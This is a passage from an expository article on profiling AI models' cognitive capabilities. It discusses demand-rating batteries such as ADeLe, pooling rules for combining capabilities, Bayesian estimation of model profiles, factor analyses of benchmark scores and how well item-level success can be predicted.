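| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge; long and unusual items |

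Many of the positive claims rest on benchmarks near the top of the table. But when researchers gave models the six USAMO problems in 2025, only one model scored above 20%, and the researchers concluded that current systems were inadequate for rigorous proofs. These results don't contradict each other, because a model at about level 3.5 in reasoning would do well on GSM8K and badly on USAMO.

A harder benchmark may also demand no more reasoning than an easier one. GPQA Diamond is a selection of the more difficult GPQA questions, but it demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. The extra difficulty comes mainly from specialist knowledge, so a model may improve on GPQA Diamond by learning more science, without getting better at reasoning.

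The effect of an increase in demand depends on the model's level. With a slope of 1, raising the demand from level 3 to level 4 lowers the success rate of a model at level 3.5 from 62% to 38%, but that of a model at level 7 only from 98% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's 14B distillation did much worse on the hard part of OlymMATH than on the easy part because its level lies in the range where the reasoning demands increase. They add that much weaker or stronger models may lose fewer than ten points.

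Reasoning probably doesn't fully explain that drop. The average reasoning demand of the hard part is at most one level higher, and the curve would need a steep slope of about 2.4 for one level to take the model from 61.8% to 13.3%. Zhou and colleagues also find small increases in atypicality, volume and metacognitive demands, though they don't think atypicality and volume were decisive.

Zhou and colleagues' most contentious reinterpretation concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models could solve the puzzle with small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models do not really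 reason, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume.

The arithmetic partly supports them. In the Tower of Hanoi, three discs take at least seven moves and ten discs take 1,023, but the rule for choosing each move stays the same. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve the three-disc puzzle in 99% of attempts and the ten-disc puzzle in only 36%. With twelve discs, which take 4,095 moves, it would succeed less than 2% of the time. A tiny, constant error rate per move can therefore make the success rate collapse suddenly as discs are added.

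But this explanation assumes that carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is separate from reasoning. ADeLe builds in that assumption by defining volume as an extraneous demand. Someone who thinks good reasoners should notice and correct errors as they work could accept all of Zhou and colleagues' ratings and still see the collapse as a failure of reasoning. Giving models long puzzles in short stages and checking whether the failures disappear could help settle the question.

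Microsoft summarises the reanalysis by saying that AI systems "can reason, but only up to a point". ADeLe has separate scales for logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and abstraction, so a model has at least three such points. Each marks a 50% success rate on a gradual curve, and for the strongest models it lies beyond the hardest items. The ADeLe Team's claim that ADeLe can show exactly where the point is for any given model is therefore too strong. The better part of the argument is that researchers should ask how much a model can reason instead of whether it can.

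### When slices put the blame on the wrong capability

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives an example of how a slice can mislead. A question demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. A model at level 6 in formal sciences but only level 1 in natural sciences attempts it and fails, probably for lack of natural-science knowledge. Because the formal-science demand is higher, the failure counts against the model's formal-science level and makes it look lower than it is. The natural-science slice leaves the question out, so it loses evidence of the model's weakness there.

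Slices also don't account for how many other demands an item makes. The post compares a question at level 5 in reasoning and at most level 2 in everything else with a question at level 5 in everything. The second is surely harder, but both count equally as level-5 reasoning items. If most of a battery's reasoning items are like the second, models will seem worse at reasoning than they are.

A shortcut can cause the opposite error. Another question in the post asks for the exact distance between two small villages, which the solver is supposed to calculate from several documents. A model that has memorized the distance can skip the calculation, and its success will still count as evidence of attention and reasoning.

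Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their slices depend on which demands occur together in the battery, and that the results may be poorly calibrated when items are far from pure. This limits their claim that a model's level does not depend on the mix of items. Adding copies of the hardest items does not change the level, but replacing half of the physics questions with others that require equally advanced mathematics would lower the natural sciences level of a model that is weak in mathematics.

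They did repeat the analysis with a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, made by finding the items whose demand profiles were very similar to those of their ten nearest neighbours and removing 90% of these at random. The remaining 6,179 items gave almost the same profiles. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the number of items, but all the items still come from the same 20 benchmarks. A stronger test would be to build a second battery from different benchmarks and check whether the levels stay the same.

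Some parts of the curves also rest on very few items. The level-5 slice has only one item for verbal expression and 13 for understanding other minds, where a single answer changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points. The logistic curve fits spatial reasoning poorly for several models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a shortage of items at levels 1 and 2.

No item in the battery has zero demand on every scale, so the start of each curve is an extrapolation too. Zhou and colleagues interpret the curve's height at zero as a model's basic reliability on tasks that demand almost nothing. This height is often far below 100% for Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, because they frequently repeat a question instead of answering it. A low level for such a model may have little to do with the capability being measured, because its failure to follow instructions lowers all 18 levels.

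## Estimating all capabilities at once when tasks demand several

Slicing the items by one capability discards every item that demands more of another, and the remaining items still mix several demands. Evaluators can instead keep all the items and estimate all the capabilities together, but they then need a pooling rule, a formula that combines an agent's margins on several capabilities into a single probability of success.

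The predicted chance of success depends heavily on the rule used to combine capabilities. The agent that is two levels short in planning for the building timetable has three levels to spare in language. Its chance of success is 12% based on planning alone and 95% based on language alone. Averaging the two margins gives +0.5, which means a 62% chance, while multiplying the two chances gives 11%.

### Compensation and bottlenecks

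Averaging the margins assumes that strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying the chances assumes instead that the weakest required capability limits the result, however strong the others are. For the timetable, 11% is more believable, because an agent needs more than fluent language to put building jobs in the right order.

Prunty and colleagues give everyday examples of compensation and bottlenecks. People who tend to forget their intentions can compensate by planning their day carefully. Excellent spatial reasoning, however, will not help a driver who has never learned to operate a car, so that missing knowledge is a bottleneck. The harness can turn a bottleneck into compensation. An agent with a poor memory can make up for it by taking good notes, but only if the harness gives it somewhere to write them.

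### The Q-matrix and cognitive diagnosis

Educational researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In 1983 Tatsuoka formalised the Q-matrix, a table with a row for each test item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 otherwise. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which gets a 1 for both fractions and equations because a student needs both skills to solve it.

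Cognitive diagnosis models use the Q-matrix to infer which skills a student has. The basic model, DINA (2001), gives each student a profile, as *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) explains. For example, a student who has mastered skills 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4 has the profile [1, 0, 1, 0]. Students who have all the skills an item requires answer it correctly unless they slip, and all others have to guess. If the chance of a slip is 10% and that of a lucky guess is 20%, a student with both skills solves the equation 90% of the time. A student who lacks only fractions solves it 20% of the time, as does a student who lacks both skills.

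DINA therefore treats every listed skill as necessary, whereas DINO, from 2006, treats any one of them as enough. G-DINA, from 2011, allows a different chance of success for every combination of skills.

According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), the main obstacle to using these models widely is that experts have to build the Q-matrix by hand. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, automated much of this work for 903 difficult mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into 28 groups by the similarity of their texts and solutions, and had a language model describe the skill behind each group. They then used the answers of 2,765 language models to correct the Q-matrix while estimating which skills each model had. Because 28 skills give about 268 million yes/no profiles, they needed a method that does not go through every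 profile.

A yes/no profile can record that a model has mastered a skill, but not up to what level of demand. Yes/no tags on items have the same drawback.

### Adding abilities or multiplying them

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the yes/no skills with abilities that can take any value. It comes in a compensatory and a non-compensatory form, shown here for two abilities:

compensatory: chance = logistic(w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)

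non-compensatory: chance = logistic(ability₁ − difficulty₁) × logistic(ability₂ − difficulty₂)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve used for a single capability. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the item depends on each ability.

Choosing the wrong form causes the largest errors for uneven profiles. Tamano and colleagues studied fitting the compensatory form when the non-compensatory one is true. Earlier studies had found that the error is small on average, especially when people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the other. But for a learner who is strong in one skill and weak in the other, the compensatory form substantially underestimates the stronger skill, because it counts some of the failures caused by the weak skill against both. AI systems are known for uneven profiles, so the small average error found in studies of people may not hold for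 them. Tamano and colleagues did not examine the opposite mistake, fitting the non-compensatory form to tasks that allow compensation.

The non-compensatory form is also harder to fit, because every item needs a separate difficulty for each ability. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) tried to fit it to a well-known physics test, but the estimation never converged. Demand ratings remove much of this problem, because once raters have fixed how much memory and planning an item demands, the statistical model only has to estimate the agent's level of each ability.

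There is some evidence from language models that planning involves bottlenecks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds and compared several statistical models of the results. A statistical model with two abilities that multiply predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both a model with a single ability and a model with two abilities that add up.

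The comparison with addition is weaker evidence than it appears, because Huang and colleagues' compensatory formula gives both abilities the same weight on every item. Only the sum of the abilities affects its predictions, so it is equivalent to the single-ability formula and could hardly have predicted better. A fairer comparison would use a formula that lets some items depend more on one ability and others more on the other.

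One of the two abilities concerns single actions, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, and it improved with larger models and step-by-step reasoning. The other concerns which situations a planner can ever reach and which intermediate steps every plan must include, and it hardly improved. If this division holds up, a single level for "planning" combines an ability that is improving with one that hardly is. Huang and colleagues inferred both abilities from patterns in the answers, whereas capability profiling starts from ratings of what each task demands.

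### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed the method that Prunty and colleagues later adapted. Their models, called measurement layouts, are diagrams of how an item's features and an agent's capabilities combine to produce success or failure, with a formula for each connection. The researcher chooses the formulas, for example a product when weakness in any one capability limits performance, or a sum when strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

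Burden and colleagues explain the reasoning with a reward that disappears behind one of three walls. To get it, an agent has to understand that the reward still exists (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind and find a way there. An agent that fails could lack any of these abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that demand a lot of memory or navigation, it probably lacks object permanence. They call this triangulation. It needs results from only one agent, provided the tasks vary enough, whereas item response theory needs many test-takers.

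Their first test covered 68 agents on 69 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. The demands were how far away the reward was, how small it was and whether it lay behind the agent. The layout converted these into a margin for navigation and a margin for vision, turned each margin into a chance of success and multiplied the two chances. It also included a left or right bias for each agent and a noise level for unexplained failures.

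An agent called Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks. Burden and colleagues estimated its navigation at 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3 and its vision at 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9, with wide uncertainty for both. They also held out a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted the agents' results on them. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, these predictions were better than those based on the overall success rate.

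Nobody knows the true capabilities of the competition's agents, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on object-permanence tasks. The other team tried to work out each agent's capability profile without knowing how the agents had been made. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had object permanence but some other specific weakness.

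A layout can only be used to find explanations that its designers included, and the second team misjudged some agents. One invented agent could handle hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout did not include task type, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms, which were present in all the other object-permanence tasks. The team also failed to spot agents that imitated object permanence by going to where they had last seen the reward.

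Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) later applied layouts to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which analyses a 2024 contest in cooperation and negotiation. They found that the best agents differed from a standard comparison agent mainly in persuasion. All the contestants used the same language model, Gemma 2, and submitted only the harness around it, so the differences between the agents' profiles came from the harnesses.

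### From margins to a chance of success

Prunty and colleagues' model has eight capabilities and uses only rated demands. A pooling rule combines the agent's margins on the capabilities an item demands into one number. The model then adds an intercept, a constant that makes success more or less likely on every item, and the logistic curve converts the total into a probability of success.

The simplest rule they consider is mean pooling:

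chance = logistic(intercept + average margin)

This is full compensation, since two extra levels in one capability cancel out a shortfall of two levels in another. To allow for bottlenecks, they use a "soft minimum", which gives more influence to the lowest margins:

pooled margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The temperature τ controls how strict the rule is. As τ approaches 0, the formula turns into the mean, and as τ grows, it approaches the lowest margin. Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1. With an intercept of 0, the chance of success then simplifies to:

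chance = 1 / (1 + average of e^(−margin))

Suppose an agent has a margin of +2 on memory and −2 on planning. The average margin is 0, so mean pooling gives a 50% chance of success. The soft minimum averages e^−2 (about 0.14) and e^2 (about 7.39) to get 3.76, which gives a chance of 1/4.76, or about 21%. A strict minimum uses only the planning margin and gives about 12%.

The soft minimum becomes more lenient as an item demands more capabilities, because the formula averages over all of them. In Prunty and colleagues' battery, the shares of items that demand each capability add up to 613%, so the average item demands about six of the eight. The table compares the rules for an agent that falls two levels short in planning and exceeds every other demand by two levels.

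| Rule | Two capabilities | Six capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 79% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 21% | 43% |
| Strict minimum | 12% | 12% |

A temperature of 1 is therefore a compromise. At that setting, an agent with one serious weakness still has a fair chance of succeeding on a typical item.

### Working backwards to the levels

These formulas predict results from known capability levels. Evaluators need to infer the levels from the results, and Prunty and colleagues do this with Bayesian estimation. They begin with a prior, which describes how plausible each level is before considering the results. For each capability, the prior is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A computer then draws thousands of possible profiles, favouring those that are plausible under the prior and make the agent's actual successes and failures likely. The average of a capability's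 draws is its estimated level, and their spread measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

The calculation always produces an estimate, even when the results contain little information. A capability level is identifiable only if changing it would change the results the model predicts. If the model predicts the same results for two profiles, more runs on the same items cannot distinguish them.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of overlapping demands when they applied layouts to Melting Pot, a contest for groups of agents. The organisers had tagged its 51 test scenarios with 16 demands, but the tags for time pressure, ostracism and partner choice applied to exactly the same scenarios. An agent that could not cope with ostracism would have had the same results as one that could not cope with time pressure, so the researchers kept only one of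 the three tags.

In the workplace battery, the overlap is less complete but affects many more capabilities, so Prunty and colleagues merged their 16 capabilities into eight. For example, they combined causal reasoning with the ability to see what an object is good for as "instrumental reasoning", and theory of mind with the perception of emotions as "social cognition".

Merging did not solve the problem for language, which every item demands, almost always at a low level. "Information integration and control", the group that includes working memory, also covers nearly every item. Under mean pooling, raising an agent's language level by one and lowering its integration level by one would leave every forecast the same. The results can therefore be used to estimate the sum of the two levels, but not each level separately.

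### Twenty simulated agents

Prunty and colleagues tested whether their method could recover a known profile by simulating 20 agents. They drew the agents' levels at random from the prior, generated results on the whole battery with an average success rate of 60%, and estimated the levels from those results. They repeated this with five temperatures, each time generating and analysing the results with the same temperature. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated levels for three of the temperatures.

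| Capability | τ = 0 (mean) | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

An evaluator could get correlations as high as the 0.61 and 0.67 found under the mean without separating language from integration, because two unrelated quantities that vary equally each have a correlation of about 0.71 with their sum.

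The soft minimum does much better on these two capabilities because it gives them separate effects. When an item demands more language, the language margin comes closer to being the bottleneck, so failures on such items mainly lower the estimate of language ability. Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because the worst-recovered capability was recovered best at that setting, at 0.76.

Simulation is a reasonable way to choose a method that can work, but it is not evidence that the rule is true, because the simulated agents obeyed whichever rule Prunty and colleagues then used to analyse them. If real tasks allow more compensation between capabilities than the soft minimum assumes, the soft minimum will still separate language from integration, but that separation will be partly an artefact. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not test the rule on real results.

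They also used the simulated agents to decide how to treat the intercept. Adding one to all of an agent's levels and subtracting one from its intercept changes none of the predictions, so if every agent has its own intercept, the results cannot show how capable it is overall. Estimates of the profile's shape, meaning how far each level lies above or below the agent's average, had a correlation of 0.92 with the truth whichever way Prunty and colleagues treated the intercept. For estimates of the overall level, the correlation was 0.12 with separate intercepts and 0.98 with one intercept for all agents.

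The figure of 0.98 again benefits from the design, since all the simulated agents had the same intercept, which real systems may not. For example, if a system often gives its answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read, a separate intercept could absorb those failures, as the noise level did in the Animal-AI layout. With a shared intercept, the failures must lower one or more of the system's capability levels. A shared intercept also makes the levels relative to the other systems in the analysis, so adding or removing a system could shift them all.

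### Six real models

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published profiles of three Google models and three OpenAI models. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.3% of the items correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 68.4%, o4-mini 61.8%, GPT-5-nano 56.0%, GPT-4o-mini 48.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 44.8%. The table gives the averages across the six models and the range of their estimated levels.

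| Capability | Items that demand it | Accuracy on those items | Average level | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 | 2.95 to 6.34 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 | 2.59 to 4.79 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 | 2.22 to 5.03 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 | 2.21 to 5.06 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 | 2.67 to 4.51 |
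| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 | 0.03 to 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 | −0.51 to 2.05 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 | −0.34 to 1.58 |

On average, the models are strong in semantic memory, language and social cognition, and weak in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Prunty and colleagues emphasise that the profiles have similar shapes, and conclude that the best models stand out for planning and cognitive control rather than for knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the group's weakness in planning, scoring 4.25 while the next-best model scores 2.37.

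Some of the other estimates are surprising. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest accuracy but the lowest level in episodic memory, while GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, has the highest level. GPT-4o-mini comes first in instrumental reasoning and last in planning. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest level in object permanence, although it answered the fewest items correctly.

The bottleneck rule may help explain this. When GPT-4o-mini fails an item that demands both planning and instrumental reasoning, its very low planning level accounts for the failure, so the failure does little to lower its estimated instrumental reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans well, so its remaining failures have to lower its estimates for other capabilities. This is the correct way to interpret failures if the rule is right, but if the rule is wrong, a model could appear to have a poor memory mainly because it plans well. A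 simple check would be to compare the two models on items that demand episodic memory and little else.

All the items are text-based, and Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the notes and tools that a harness would supply. They point out that software for tracking objects out of view could make up for a model's weak object permanence. The profiles therefore don't apply to complete agents built on these models.

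### Small differences in accuracy, large differences in level

The accuracies in the table range from about 46% to 65%, while the average levels range from 0.29 to 5.59. On the logistic scale, the accuracy range equals only about 0.8 levels, and the range of average levels is more than six times as large.

Part of the explanation is that some differences between the models' capabilities don't show up in the accuracies. Every item demands language, so accuracy on items that demand language equals overall accuracy, 58.8%. The same is true of information integration and control, and accuracy on items that demand semantic memory differs by only 0.2 points. These three accuracies would be almost identical whatever the models' strengths and weaknesses. The statistical model also uses how success changes as each demand rises. If models do about as well on items that demand a lot of knowledge as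 on items that demand little, their semantic memory is probably not what limits them.

The pooling rule accounts for some of the rest. Under the soft minimum, a capability well above the bottleneck has little effect on success, so only a large difference in its level can explain even a small difference in results. Suppose an item demands only memory and planning, and an agent's planning margin is −1. The table shows how the agent's chance of success changes as its memory improves.

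| Memory margin | Mean | Soft minimum, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% | 39% |
| +4 | 82% | 42% |

Three extra levels of memory raise accuracy by 32 points under the mean but by only three under the soft minimum. An evaluator who sees a three-point difference in accuracy could therefore infer a memory gap of three levels using the soft minimum, but only a small fraction of a level using the mean.

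The prior pulls every estimate towards 3, so the wide spread must have come from the real results, which, given the rule, pushed semantic memory up and object permanence down. Of the 48 estimates for the real models, 18 fall outside the range of levels that the simulation tested (1.08 to 4.60), including all but one of those for semantic memory and all but one of those for object permanence. The good recovery in the simulation is therefore weakest as evidence for the most striking parts of the real profiles.

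The estimates for the three weakest capabilities are also hard to separate from others. In the draws for a typical model, object permanence has an absolute correlation of 0.73 with at least one other capability, instrumental reasoning 0.66 and planning 0.61. It is safer to conclude that the models struggle somewhere among these three capabilities than to rely on their exact order.

Object permanence has the lowest level and clearly the lowest accuracy, so its last place does not depend entirely on the pooling rule. Semantic memory's estimated lead of almost two levels over integration depends much more on the rule, because their accuracies are nearly equal and the mean could barely separate them.

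Prunty and colleagues leave the question of which pooling rule real tasks follow to future work, but they already have the results for a first test. They could fit the model with different temperatures to most of the six systems' answers, then check which temperature best predicts the rest. The two kinds of rule often make similar predictions, so the most useful items would be those where a system's capabilities far exceed one demand and fall far short of another.

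## Whether a profile says more than one overall score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single overall score may give users most of the information in a profile. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does. If memory, planning and language scores are also strongly correlated, estimating them separately adds work and error but little information.

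How serious this is depends on what the profile is for. Suppose three models have levels 1, 2 and 3 in planning and 4, 5 and 6 in language, respectively. One number per model is enough to rank them, because each model is better than the one before it in both capabilities. But that number doesn't show that all three will start to fail at a much lower difficulty in planning than in language.

### How factor analysis works

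The usual way to find out how many capabilities a set of scores reflects is factor analysis. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the columns are correlated. With two factors, a model's score on a test (in standardised units) is:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + remainder

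Each model has its own score on each factor, and each test has its own loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test depends on it. The part of a test score that the factors don't explain is specific to that test. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, here 81% and 64%.

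Once the factors are calculated, researchers name each one by deciding what the tests with high loadings on it have in common. In capability profiling, they name the capabilities first and then group tasks by them.

### Three factors, one or two

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). These two effects would partly cancel out in an overall score.

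This is a small sample for so many tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly. It is somewhat reassuring that a second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, also produced three factors.

Ilić reported a single general factor later in 2023. The fuller journal version, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (first version 2023), covers 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

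Even here, a model with only a general factor fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but besides the general factor they found only a weaker one that combined knowledge and reading. The tests were also fairly similar to one another, with none measuring spatial ability, for example, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor.

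*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper presents this as evidence for a general capability, but also as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores capturing the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude.

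Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many independent abilities may improve together because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce much the same correlations, but if the abilities are independent, a high overall score is little evidence that a model will do well on a task no developer has trained for. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for independent abilities, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

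### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the single dimension at face value. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it, which gives each model one capability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope:

benchmark score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to put models on one scale even if those models have no benchmark in common.

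Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but they chose to use one for simplicity, and it works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average, although these were the same scores they had used to fit the curves. It also explained 85% of the variance in the models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A time horizon measures how long people need for the tasks a model can complete.

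The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Together these indices form a small profile, though one divided by subject rather than by cognitive capability.

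An overall score can also be unreliable. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warned that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

### Capabilities that every model has or lacks

The ADeLe Team's main reply is that factor analysis misses any capability that all the models in a sample share or that they all lack. If no model can remember yesterday's conversation, the analysis finds no memory factor, even though a user may need to know that the models lack this kind of memory.

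The choice of models can also create a general factor. Suppose half the models in a sample were released in 2023 and half in 2025. Within each half, planning and language scores are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the newer models score 40 points higher on both. Across the whole sample, planning and language then have a correlation of 0.8, entirely because of the release dates. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Some of its data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

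Studies have found one, two and three factors, and the ADeLe Team blame these conflicting results on changing samples and narrow sets of benchmarks. This is plausible, since the studies used different models and tests. They also argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three capabilities and that their capabilities are jagged. This argument is weaker, because the three models with much higher levels in language than in planning are all jagged, yet a single factor explains every difference between them.

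Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that a model can do most things, or that it has no serious gaps.

### Predicting success on single items

These arguments show that correlations between benchmarks don't rule out a useful profile. To show that profiling is useful, its supporters need to use profiles to predict something they can't predict from an overall score, such as which new items a model will get right.

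The standard measure for such predictions is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model gets right than to a random item the model gets wrong. Suppose a predictor gives 90% and 60% to two items the model gets right, and 70% and 20% to two it gets wrong. Pairing each right item with each wrong one makes four pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

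An overall score also gives 0.5, because it implies the same chance of success on every item.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) for each of their 15 models. Each was trained on one model's results to predict from an item's demand ratings whether that model would succeed, and was then tested on unseen items. On new items from familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for o1. On items from tasks missing from the training data, it was 0.851 for GPT-4o and 0.809 for o1.

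Zhou and colleagues also built two predictors that use an item's text instead of demand ratings. One uses GloVe, an older method of turning words into numbers, and the other uses a Llama language model. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 80% of the items to which the predictor gives an 80% chance. On familiar tasks, the text-based predictors were noticeably less well calibrated than those that used demand ratings, which were almost perfectly calibrated. The predictors that used demand ratings are also easier to interpret, since a developer can see which ratings led to a low forecast.

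### How many ratings does an item need?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether one number, difficulty, is enough to describe each item, as a defender of the single overall score might argue. They had GPT-4o rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. They also tried smaller sets of ADeLe ratings and two other classifications. The table shows the average AUROC for the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

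| Ratings the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 (18 scales and unguessability) | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
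| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

The single difficulty rating alone achieves about two thirds of the full set's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks, and about four fifths on new benchmarks. The extra ratings therefore help least on new benchmarks, where users would most like to rely on them. For DeepSeek's 14B distillation, the single rating even did slightly better on new benchmarks than the six most useful ADeLe ratings (0.703 against 0.691). On average, though, the full set does better than the single rating in all three settings, so items differ in more than difficulty.

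Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals into six levels, from recalling knowledge to evaluating it. Miller and Tang's taxonomy covers six kinds of use, such as summarising and technical assistance. Both gave much worse predictions than the plain difficulty rating, so describing an item in cognitive terms, or by the kind of work it involves, does not guarantee good predictions. ADeLe's advantage must come from its particular scales and from rating how demanding each item is on each scale.

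The atypicality, volume and unguessability ratings describe how unusual an item is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess, not which cognitive capabilities it demands. Together they still reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, and 0.809 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks contain many demands unrelated to what they are said to measure. The result also means that a high AUROC is not in itself evidence that a predictor has captured memory, reasoning or any other capability.

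However, leaving these three ratings out lowers predictive performance by only 0.011 on familiar tasks, and the other 16 predict better than the three in every setting. Performance also drops most for the three on new benchmarks, where they predict less well than the single difficulty rating. This suggests that part of what a predictor learns from them is specific to particular benchmarks, such as how many answer options the questions have.

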